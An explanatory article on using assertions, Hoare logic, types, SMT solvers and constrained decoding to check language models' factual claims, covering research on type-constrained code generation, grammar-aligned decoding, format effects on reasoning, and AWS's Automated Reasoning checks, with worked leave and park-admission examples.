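# Formal specifications and runtime checks on the factual claims of language models

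## What are assertions, types and formal specifications?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, which can be false. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false or when the model's source material does not support it.

One proposed remedy comes from logic and software engineering. Someone writes a formal specification, a precise statement, in logic or as types, of what an output must satisfy. A separate program then tests each output against the specification when the system produces it, before anyone relies on it. This test is called a runtime check. Computer scientists developed these ideas long before language models existed, for programs that divide numbers or sort lists. The ideas also apply to factual claims. A check can establish that a claim follows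 from stated rules and data, but the claim is guaranteed to be true only if those rules and data are right.

### Assertions and the Hoare triple

An assertion is a condition that must hold at a given point of a program or for a given output. Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann included "assertion boxes" in the flow diagrams they devised in the mid-1940s (*Flow Diagrams, Assertions, and Formal Methods* recounts the history of these diagrams). In a 1949 talk at Cambridge on how to check a program, Alan Turing said the programmer should write down "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). He also asked for a quantity that continually decreases as the program runs, to show that the machine would stop.

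Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a full method of proof. He attached a proposition to every connection between the boxes of a flowchart. For each box, one proves that if the incoming proposition is true when control enters, the outgoing proposition is true when control leaves, if it ever does. It follows by induction on the number of steps that if the first proposition is true when the program starts, the last proposition is true if the program finishes.

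Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text. His notation, in its modern form, is

{P} S {Q}

and it means that if the assertion P is true before the program S starts, then the assertion Q is true when S finishes. P is the precondition, Q the postcondition, and the whole expression a Hoare triple. Hoare's own example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

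```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

At the end, q should be the quotient and r the remainder, so the postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q. The proof relies on that equation being true before the loop begins, when r is x and q is 0, and on each pass preserving it, which happens because the pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is always 17. Programmers call a condition that each pass preserves a loop invariant. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines and covers every pair of nonnegative whole numbers.

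Hoare pointed out that the triple describes the result only if the program terminates. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 each time and runs forever, but the triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish. So the proof, though correct, does not show that the program always delivers the quotient.

### One run and every run

A proof of the triple covers every run of the division program, whereas running it on 17 and 5 and getting a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2 checks only one. In 1969 Hoare complained that programmers tried a reasonable variety of cases and then believed that the program would always work. He hoped they would come to prove their programs correct instead.

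Assertions are useful even without a proof. A tool can turn an assertion into a few lines of code that check the condition while the program runs and report any failure. Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, traces such systems back to a 1975 conference and describes one he built for the programming language C. His simplest example specifies a whole-number square root. The precondition is that the argument x is not negative. The postcondition is that the result y is not negative and that y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². For x = 30, the result 5 passes, since 30 lies between 25 and 36, and the result 6 fails. The check needs only the input, the output and the condition, so it works without computing a square root itself and regardless of how the program found its result.

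Runtime checks are attractive for language models because they can test a single answer without a proof that the model's factual statements will be true. Hoare started from the idea that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A language model consists mostly of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to deduce from them that its factual statements will be true.

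Proof and runtime checking also combine well. According to an article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the designers of the language Euclid (1977) thought of having a theorem prover delete every assertion it could prove and compiling the rest into runtime checks. Property-based testing falls between the two. A tool generates thousands of random inputs and tests one general condition on each result. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on writing software with language models, gives the example of a sorting function and the condition that no element of the result may exceed the next. A function that returned an empty list for every input would pass. Rosenblum's specification of sorting prevents this with a further clause, which requires the result to contain the same elements as the input. Such a clause is easy to leave out, and testing against the shorter specification cannot reveal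 the omission.

The engineer Bertrand Meyer made assertions part of the everyday organisation of software, in an approach called design by contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares a call from one piece of a program to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. The client's duties correspond to the precondition and the courier's to the postcondition. A failed precondition therefore means the error is in the calling code, while a failed postcondition means it is in the routine that was called. In Meyer's language Eiffel, a compiler option sets which assertions the system checks at run time, from none, through preconditions only (the default), to all.

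Programmers were slow to adopt assertions. Rosenblum found in 1995 that few used them, partly because assertion tools worked poorly with other tools and partly because nobody knew which assertions caught the most faults. Clarke and Rosenblum published a history of the subject in 2006, *A historical perspective on runtime assertion checking in software development*. When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from his university in 1999, he was surprised to find assertions all over the company's code. The developers used them to locate errors during overnight tests, rather than for proofs, and removed the slower ones before delivery. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his basic mistake to have set proof in opposition to testing.

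For Meyer, a failed assertion always reveals a bug, and the main use of monitoring is to find and fix bugs. Ordinary conditional code should handle unusual cases the programmer expects. Language models fit this tradition awkwardly in this respect, because false sentences are expected from them and there is no faulty line of code to fix. The check therefore has to stay on for as long as people use the system, and its designers have to decide in advance what happens when an answer fails.

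### Types

A type is a class of data, such as whole numbers, dates or pieces of text. Simple types let a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, reject an instruction to subtract a name from a date before anything runs. Passing this check proves that no run of the program will make that kind of error, though this is a modest property.

Richer types can express more of the specification. A refinement type is a type narrowed by a condition, such as the whole numbers greater than zero. A dependent type can refer to values. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which is possible only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. In a dependently typed language, the type of the multiplication function includes this requirement, so a program that violates it does not compile.

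A compiler can check whether a value matches its type before the program runs, if it has the code that produces the value. A language model produces its answer only at run time, so the program has to check the answer against the type then, unless the type already constrains the model as it generates the answer.

In an invented example, an employee asks an assistant about holidays and receives the answer "You have 12 days of leave left." The employee is entitled to 25 days a year and has taken 13. The table shows three specifications for the number in the answer, each stricter than the one above it.

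| Specification of the number of days left | What it excludes | "12 days" | "9 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number | "plenty", "about a dozen", 12.5 | passes | passes |
| A whole number from 0 to 25 | also −3 and 40 | passes | passes |
| left = 25 − taken, where taken = 13 | every number except 12 | passes | fails |

The top row is a simple type and the middle row is a refinement type. The equation in the bottom row can serve as a dependent type, because the permitted value of "left" depends on the value of "taken". The false answer "9 days" satisfies both the type and the range because 9 is an ordinary number of days to have left. Only the equation excludes that answer, and it can do so only because it uses a fact about this employee.

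A false acceptance is a wrong claim that passes a check, as "9 days" passes the range. A check can also reject correct claims, as the whole-number type does if the employer grants half days. These rejections lower the check's recall, the share of correct claims that it accepts. The system abstains when it withholds a claim because the check did not pass it. A check that rejected everything would never make a false acceptance, but its recall would be zero.

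### Propositions, proofs and solvers

Types can also be read as propositions, and the members of a type as proofs of its proposition. This is called the Curry-Howard correspondence, after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. In the leave example, the proposition 12 = 25 − 13 is a type with a member, the short calculation that proves it. The false proposition 9 = 25 − 13 is also a well-formed type, but it has no members.

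Checking a proof then means checking a type, which a machine can do. In a proof assistant such as Lean, this is done by the proof kernel, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. Mathematicians, search programs and language models can all propose proofs, using any method. As long as the kernel works correctly, their mistakes lead at worst to a rejected proof.

In logic, a claim is entailed if it is true in every situation that the rules and premises allow, and consistent if it is true in at least one of them. Suppose a system's only premise is that the balance lies between 0 and 25. Then "12 days" and "9 days" are both consistent, but neither is entailed. Adding the equation and the fact that the employee has taken 13 days makes "12 days" entailed and "9 days" inconsistent. "Your manager likes you" is still consistent but not entailed, so a check for consistency alone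 would let it through.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether formulas about numbers, Booleans (values that are either true or false) and similar data can all be true together. It tests for consistency directly. To test for entailment, one gives it the premises along with the opposite of the claim:

- taken = 13
- left = 25 − taken
- left ≠ 12

No values satisfy all of these formulas at once, so the claim is true whenever the premises are, which means the premises entail it. If the last line is left ≠ 9 instead, the solver finds values that satisfy every formula, with left = 12, and these are a counterexample to the answer "9 days". *Extended Static Checking*, a retrospective on a family of tools for finding errors in programs, describes the same method. An automatic theorem prover searches for counterexamples, and the tool translates each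 one into a warning that a programmer can understand. On difficult formulas a solver may return "unknown", which leaves open whether the premises entail the claim.

Contradictory premises entail every claim. If one record shows 13 days taken and another shows 16, no situation fits both, so there is no situation in which the premises are true and a claim is false. The premises therefore entail 12 days, 9 days and 400 days alike. It helps to check that the premises are consistent before drawing conclusions from them.

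A proof system is sound if the premises entail every claim it can prove from them, so no claim it proves has a counterexample. It is complete if it can prove every claim the premises entail, so any claim it can't prove has a counterexample. Floyd wanted his flowchart rules to have both properties. He considered soundness (his word was "consistent") indispensable, and completeness preferable but not always attainable. Neither property guarantees that the premises are true. This is easy to forget because philosophers call an argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true.

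### Prose about the world

Hoare's division program leaves four numbers in the computer's memory, and its postcondition concerns only those numbers. A language model's answer is text, and its factual claims are usually about things outside the computer's memory.

A language model's claim is written in prose, so a person or program has to translate it into a formula before a solver or kernel can work on it. For example, "You have 12 days of leave left" might become left = 12. This translation is called formalization, and another language model often does it. A formalization is faithful if it means what the sentence means. Faithfulness can be uncertain even in this example, because "left" might or might not include days that the employee has booked for December but not yet taken, or days carried over from last year. A solver works on the formula it receives, so an unfaithful formula can pass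 even when the sentence is false.

Most answers also lack a specification. The equation for leave exists because some employer has a rule about leave. *The Specification Spectrum* observes that for a messy real-world application a complete formal specification is often longer, and harder to write, than the application itself, and a general-purpose assistant may receive questions about anything. Hoare wrote in 2009 that verification of ordinary software works only against errors that someone has specified accurately, and that it "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

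A statement about leave concerns the days on which a person was actually away from work, but a program can inspect only a record of them. At best, a system can obtain an attested fact, which is a datum that a trusted tool read from a named source and recorded as such. The attestation shows where the number came from, but the number may still be wrong. For example, if a clerk has entered three days of sickness as holiday, the register shows 16 days taken, the tool reads it correctly, and 25 − 16 is 9. The check then accepts "9 days" even though the correct answer is "12 days", which it rejects.

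## Can types constrain a model while it is writing?

A specification can take effect before a language model's answer is complete, because the model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. In constrained decoding, a second program checks the text so far and blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted output.

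### Masking one token at a time

Suppose the leave assistant must answer in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. A schema, a specification for JSON, requires one field called "left" that holds a whole number. The model has already produced `{"left": ` and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The probabilities are invented for this example.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After rescaling |
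|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (the start of a piece of text) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `12` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `9` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A parser, a program that analyses text according to a grammar, rejects the quotation mark because no whole number starts with one, and masks that token by setting its probability to 0. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so the program divides each by 0.5 to make them total 1. The sampling program then draws 12 or 9, and the cycle repeats. The model can end its answer only when the text is a complete permitted output.

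After each step, the text can still be completed into a valid answer, so if the model finishes, its answer will satisfy the schema. A Hoare triple similarly guarantees its postcondition only if the program terminates.

The decoder needs a program that can tell whether any continuation would make an unfinished text valid. An ordinary parser checks only complete texts, so it would reject `{"left": 1`, even though adding a closing brace would make it valid JSON. Efficient programs that can check unfinished texts exist for the grammars of formats such as JSON, and OpenAI, among others, offers the technique as "structured outputs". A grammar can also list the numbers from 0 to 25, which imposes the refinement type from the leave example, but both specifications still allow the wrong answer 9.

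### From grammars to types

Most constrained decoders use context-free grammars, which describe how the parts of a text may fit together. Such a grammar can ensure that every opening bracket has a closing one, but not that a program declares a variable before using it or passes text to a function that expects text, because these rules depend on earlier parts of the program.

This is a serious gap for program code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, collected programs that six models had written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors. In one of their examples, a program has converted text into a number called `num` and then breaks off partway through a function call, at `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` expects text as its first argument. The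 table shows five ways to continue.

| Continuation | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | no variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not text |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | converts `num` into text |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B, one of the six models, generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the type constraint, it generated `.toString()`.

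To make these decisions, Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton, which reads a program character by character and moves between states as it reads. Each state records the position in the grammar, the variables declared so far, their types and the type required at the current point. The automaton is built so that every state it can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program. If it has any state left after reading a partial program, the model can still finish that program so that it is well-typed.

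This guarantee is hardest to maintain in the middle of an expression. After `num`, which is a number where the program needs text, the automaton has to determine whether some series of operations leads from one type to the other. It searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. From "number", the edge `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". This is a case of what logicians call the inhabitation problem, the question of whether a type has any members. (The false proposition 9 = 25 − 13 in the account of types as propositions was an uninhabited type.) The search is sound, so it never accepts a beginning that has no well-typed ending. But the system excludes some valid programs, partly because Mündler and colleagues require type annotations in three places where TypeScript makes them optional.

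They tested the method on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval (159 problems, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 problems, one attempt each). For programs written from scratch, they report that type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Averaging the reductions they list for each model gives 75.3% and 52.1% instead. Grammar constraints would have reduced compilation errors by at most 9.0% and 4.8%, even assuming they made every program with a syntax error compile.

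Mündler and colleagues obtained these figures by keeping every program that compiled without help and using the constraint only to regenerate the failures, because their prototype covers only part of TypeScript. Applying the constraint all the time would also block correct programs that use features outside that part.

The median time per problem rose by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The decoder draws a token, tests only that one, and draws again if it fails. With the smallest model, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time. When the decoder instead tested the whole vocabulary at each step, every problem exceeded a five-minute limit.

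Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama 34B was about to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The constraint diverted it to `.toString`, and it then added one permitted conversion after another until it reached its length limit, leaving a useless program.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *ChopChop* (2025) lets users program their own constraints on a program's meaning, such as requiring it to be equivalent to a reference program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a decoder for the language sLua that also enforces constraints that context-free grammars cannot express.

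### How masking distorts the choice

Masking guarantees a permitted output, but it also affects which permitted output the model produces. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Weighted by the model's probabilities, only 10% of A's continuations are permitted, compared with 90% of B's.

- A with a permitted continuation: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
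- B with a permitted continuation: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- any permitted output: 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42

If the model wrote freely and someone kept only the permitted outputs, about 14% of them (0.06 / 0.42) would open with A. With token-by-token masking, 60% still open with A, because both openings can lead to a permitted output and the mask therefore blocks neither. Later masks then force the text into A's permitted continuations, which together the model gave a low probability.

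Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified the missing quantity. For any partial text, let c be the probability that the model, writing freely from there, would end with a permitted output. They call this the expected future grammaticality. In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The correct probability of a token is proportional to

(the model's probability of the token) × (c after adding the token)

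whereas masking treats c as 1 whenever it is greater than 0.

The effect can be large. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1, just 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The sampling program picked 0 as the first digit about half the time, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that assigns every string the same probability, and calculates that masking produces 00000 half the time, although it should appear once in 17.

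*AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example from real code in which constrained decoding produced a call that satisfied the constraint but used the wrong function. The constraint raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%, although the model had favoured `matrix_rank`, with `linalg.matrix_rank` as the next best choice. The shared prefix "matrix_" probably explains the error, because once the decoder has accepted it, the constraint may allow only "power" to follow.

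Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The model writes freely, and a program discards every output that is not permitted. In the example with A and B this takes 2.4 attempts on average (1 / 0.42), but under a strict grammar almost every attempt fails. Park and colleagues called the task of producing only permitted outputs in the correct proportions grammar-aligned decoding, and proposed an algorithm that approaches this goal gradually. It begins with ordinary masking. After each output, it works back through the text, adds up the probability that the masks removed and lowers its estimates of c to match. After producing 00000, for example, it lowers its estimate for an opening 0, which almost never leads to a permitted string. They proved that the estimates converge to the true values.

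However, convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, their algorithm found a correct solution 1,588 times and plain masking only 12 times. On another, their algorithm succeeded 69 times and plain masking 363 times, because the estimates had barely improved and the bias of masking happened to favour the most likely output. Later papers propose corrections that need less computation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes the correction exactly for some simple classes of grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to suit the grammar, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points on three tasks when the decoder always takes the most likely permitted token.

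Even a perfect correction only restores the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs. If the correct answer is "12 days" but the model assigns a higher probability to "9 days", grammar-aligned decoding will preserve that mistake.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Apart from distortion, a constraint could also make answers worse if models reason less well when they have to produce a fixed format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started this debate in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, with experiments on models that are now old. In one experiment, they gave four models school mathematics problems and varied only the format instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

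| Model | Free text | JSON, any layout | JSON, fixed schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Broken formatting, rather than weaker reasoning, may explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop, since Tam and colleagues found parsing errors in about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors and still lost 27 points.

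Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode (a setting that guarantees valid JSON) put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a short list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

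Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, offered a theoretical explanation. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential computation per token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must solve the whole problem in the computation for one token. They proved that a model restricted in this way cannot decide, for networks of every size, whether a path leads from one point to another, assuming that two classes of problems are different, as most computer scientists believe. This limitation disappears if the grammar permits reasoning before the answer.

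Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, then applies the grammar until the closing marker. They compared this with free step-by-step reasoning and with applying the grammar throughout. GSM-Symbolic consists of math word problems whose answers are formulas. FOLIO requires the model to translate 203 passages of prose into logic for a theorem prover. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

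| Task and model | Free reasoning | Grammar throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

On FOLIO, the grammar improved on unconstrained reasoning even when it applied to the whole output. The prover rejects malformed formulas, and the grammar raised the share of Llama's outputs that the prover could parse from 57% to 86%. This grammar also allowed comments, which the model could use to reason, whereas the constrained answers on GSM-Symbolic were mostly bare formulas of 20 to 40 tokens.

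The theorem in *CRANE* covers only grammars that permit a finite number of outputs. A schema with a free-text field for reasoning permits infinitely many, and models can still lose accuracy with it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, used schemas of this kind in a larger study of ten models, four formats and tests in mathematics, science and logic. They ran the same prompt with and without a mask to locate the cause. Across the six models with public weights, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. Most of the loss therefore occurs before any masking, and better decoding algorithms can recover only a small part of it.

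One remedy was to have the model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second pass, which raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it significantly in 2. Another was to let the model think at length before it wrote the formatted answer, which helped in 43 and hurt in 11.

Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML during decoding, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. It had no such difficulty with JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes such losses to models working near the limit of their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while a smaller Haiku model lost 36 points. On a harder mathematics competition,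 even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

The early worry was therefore justified for many models, but constrained decoding itself is mostly not to blame. The evidence favours letting the model reason first and constraining only the final answer. Lee and colleagues caution that their findings concern presentation formats and do not extend to constraints that encode correctness. Type constraints do encode correctness, and in Mündler and colleagues' experiments they increased the share of programs that passed their tests, by 3.5% in relative terms for new programs and 37.0% for repairs of broken ones.

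### Functions that do not exist

Models that write code often call functions that don't exist. A model might call `pd.read_exel`, for example, although pandas, a Python library for tables of data, has no function with that name. The call amounts to a factual claim that pandas has such a function. This claim is unusually easy to check because a library has a definite list of functions and their parameters, and a program can load the library and read the list.

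As long as the check loads the right version of a library, it inspects the same library that the code will use. The record therefore can't differ from the facts, as it can with the leave register.

A type-constrained decoder can block an invented function as the model writes it, as happened with `.sort`, but a grammar cannot, because `pd.read_exel` is grammatical. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks finished code instead. The tool parses the code into a tree, finds every function call, and looks up the name in a list that it compiles from the library itself. If the name is missing, the tool substitutes the most similar one. It also has a few rules about context, such as one that flags a program for opening a `.csv` file with the function for Excel files.

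Khati and colleagues tested the tool on 200 short Python programs that used five libraries. Of the 161 programs with errors, the tool detected 141 and wrongly accepted 20. It accepted all 39 correct programs, so its recall, meaning the share of correct claims it accepted, was 100%. (Khati and colleagues use "recall" for the share of errors detected, which was 87.6%.) But 39 programs is a small sample. A tool that wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs would still have about a one in seven chance of accepting all 39.

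Some of the false acceptances were invented names such as `plt.plotx`. A complete lookup ought to catch these, so they point to weaknesses in this tool rather than in the idea. The failed repairs are harder to fix. The tool corrected 124 of the 161 faulty programs, but in some of the others it replaced a misspelled name with a real function that was wrong for the task. For instance, it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` where the program needed `np.mean` to compute an average. Both functions exist in the library, so its list of names doesn't show which one the user needed.

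### The right type and the wrong value

The same limit applies to programs that compile. On HumanEval, type constraints prevented compilation errors in 59 of the 636 programs by Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in Mündler and colleagues' experiments. Its test score rose by only 1.1 percentage points, or about 7 programs. The other 52 or so were well typed but still failed their tests. With Gemma 2 27B, the constraints made 26 more programs compile across the two problem sets, and 17 of those passed their tests. Both models had the same constraints, so the difference came from the code each model wrote within them.

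*The Constraint Tax* (2026), which concerns small models, calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". For the leave assistant, it is `{"left": 9}`. If the specification included the equation for leave, the mask would block every number except 12, and the program might as well calculate the answer without a language model. When the specification does not determine the value, the model has to choose among the permitted values, and the mask does not indicate which one is true.

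A badly designed type can cause false claims. If the schema permits only a whole number, a model that would otherwise have written "I don't know" has to produce a number, which looks as definite as any other. The designer can prevent this by also permitting a value that means "unknown". But the type accepts "unknown" and any whole number equally, so it can't ensure that the model abstains when it should.

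## How is a finished answer checked against written rules?

Constrained decoding acts while a model is writing. A checker can instead test the complete answer against rules about its subject, as the leave example tested the number of days against the equation left = 25 − taken. Someone had to write that equation first, but most organisations keep such rules in prose, in refund policies, staff handbooks and price lists. A chatbot that answers questions about these rules can easily leave out a condition or get one wrong.

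Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that tests answers against documents of this kind. AWS opened it to all customers in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the method and its experiments. It is a later version of a paper that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. All but one of its authors list AWS as an affiliation, so the evidence on ARc's accuracy comes from the company that sells it.

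The Amazon Science article *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* lists three difficulties for such a service: translating natural language into structured language, defining truth, and reasoning definitively. ARc uses language models for the translation, treats the customer's own policy document as the truth, and uses an SMT solver for the reasoning.

### From a document to a set of rules

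An and colleagues explain the method with an invented policy on admission to a park:

- Regular admission costs $50, and admission in the low season costs 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount. Any discount carries a flat processing fee of $10.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in fives. For anyone who uses them, the discount is at most 25%.
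- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

ARc turns the document into a policy model, which consists of typed variables and logical rules. Each variable has a description in English. For example, `isLowSeason` is a Boolean, and `feeAfterDiscount` is a number that stands for the fee after discounts but before tax. Two of the rules, in ordinary notation, are:

- if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee
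- 2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount

The inequality expresses the limit on credits, which may cover at most half of the fee.

For a long document, a program first cuts the text into passages. A language model looks for statements in each passage that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them. If the syntax is faulty, the program returns the error message to the model, which tries again. The program then uses numerical representations of the text to estimate how similar the variables are in meaning. It merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. If it failed to merge two names for a visitor's age, a rule that used one name could not be used to check a claim that used the other. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

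The rules can use numbers, Booleans and lists of named options, but not the logical expressions "for every" and "there exists". An and colleagues argue that companies write policies for human readers, who would struggle with complicated uses of these expressions.

A person can then vet the resulting rules, reading them either in the solver's language or in English. Fixed templates produce the English sentences, so no language model can distort them. An automatic check warns about unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the others. According to AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also links every rule to the statements in the document that support it, and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document.

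Testing is another way to find mistakes. The user can write questions and answers and specify the verdict each should receive. If a test fails, either the rules are wrong or a language model mistranslated the test. The solver can also generate test cases directly from the rules. Their verdicts don't depend on translation, so if a person disagrees with one, the rules are wrong.

In June 2026 AWS added a procedure that changes a policy model until it passes the user's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but it makes the tests part of the specification, so a test with a wrong expected verdict could lead to a wrong rule.

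### From an answer to a formula

Suppose a visitor writes that she is a senior, wants to come in the low season and has $35.40. The chatbot replies that this is not enough. A language model translates the exchange into premises (P) and a conclusion (C), using the variables of the policy model:

- P: ageClass = SENIOR, isLowSeason, totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
- C: not isEntryAllowed

The premises are the circumstances that the question and answer take for granted. ARc assumes that the visitor is over 65, without verifying it, and checks what follows. An answer that makes several claims produces several such pairs, and each gets its own verdict.

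Because a language model can mistranslate, ARc has three of them translate the same exchange, and the solver compares the results. It compares what the formulas mean, so two translations agree even if they list the premises in a different order. The confidence in a pair is the share of translations that meet two conditions:

- the translation entails "if P, then C"
- the translation does not entail that P is false

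The second condition is necessary because "if P, then C" is true whenever P is false. Without it, a translation that contradicted the premises would count as agreeing with any conclusion. If two models translated the chatbot's reply as "not isEntryAllowed" and a third translated it as "isEntryAllowed", the solver would give the pairs confidences of 2/3 and 1/3, both below the 3/3 that ARc requires by default.

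An older academic method, *LINC*, also has a language model translate premises and conclusions into logic and passes them to a theorem prover. It generates several translations too, but it takes a vote on the prover's results. Two different mistranslations can lead to the same result and so count as agreement in the vote, while comparing the formulas would reveal the difference.

### Seven possible verdicts

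ARc tests for seven outcomes in the order shown in the table. M stands for the policy model's rules, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | size limit exceeded | the text or its translation is too long |
| TranslationAmbiguous | confidence below the threshold | the translations disagree |
| NoTranslations | no formula | the policy's variables cannot express the text |
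| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | the rules contradict the premises |
| Invalid | M and P ⊨ ¬C | the conclusion must be false |
| Valid | M and P ⊨ C | the conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor ¬C | the conclusion may be true or false |

Contradictory premises entail every claim, so an answer whose premises contradict the rules meets the conditions for both Valid and Invalid. ARc therefore tests for Impossible first.

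Only a Valid verdict counts as accepting the answer, and it covers only the parts of the answer that the policy's variables express. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, ARc returns the rules that justify the verdict, so someone can repeat the proof with another program. For Satisfiable, it returns one situation in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

### Can the visitor afford the park?

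The chatbot's reply, "No, $35.40 is not enough", gets the verdict Satisfiable. The calculation shows why.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee (75% of $50) | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part paid with credits | none | $15.00 |
| Part paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
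| Price of the credits (15 × $0.60) | none | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has 6 cents to spare with 15, even though she gets a smaller discount. No other number works, because ten credits would bring the total to $37.54 and twenty would cover more than half of the fee.

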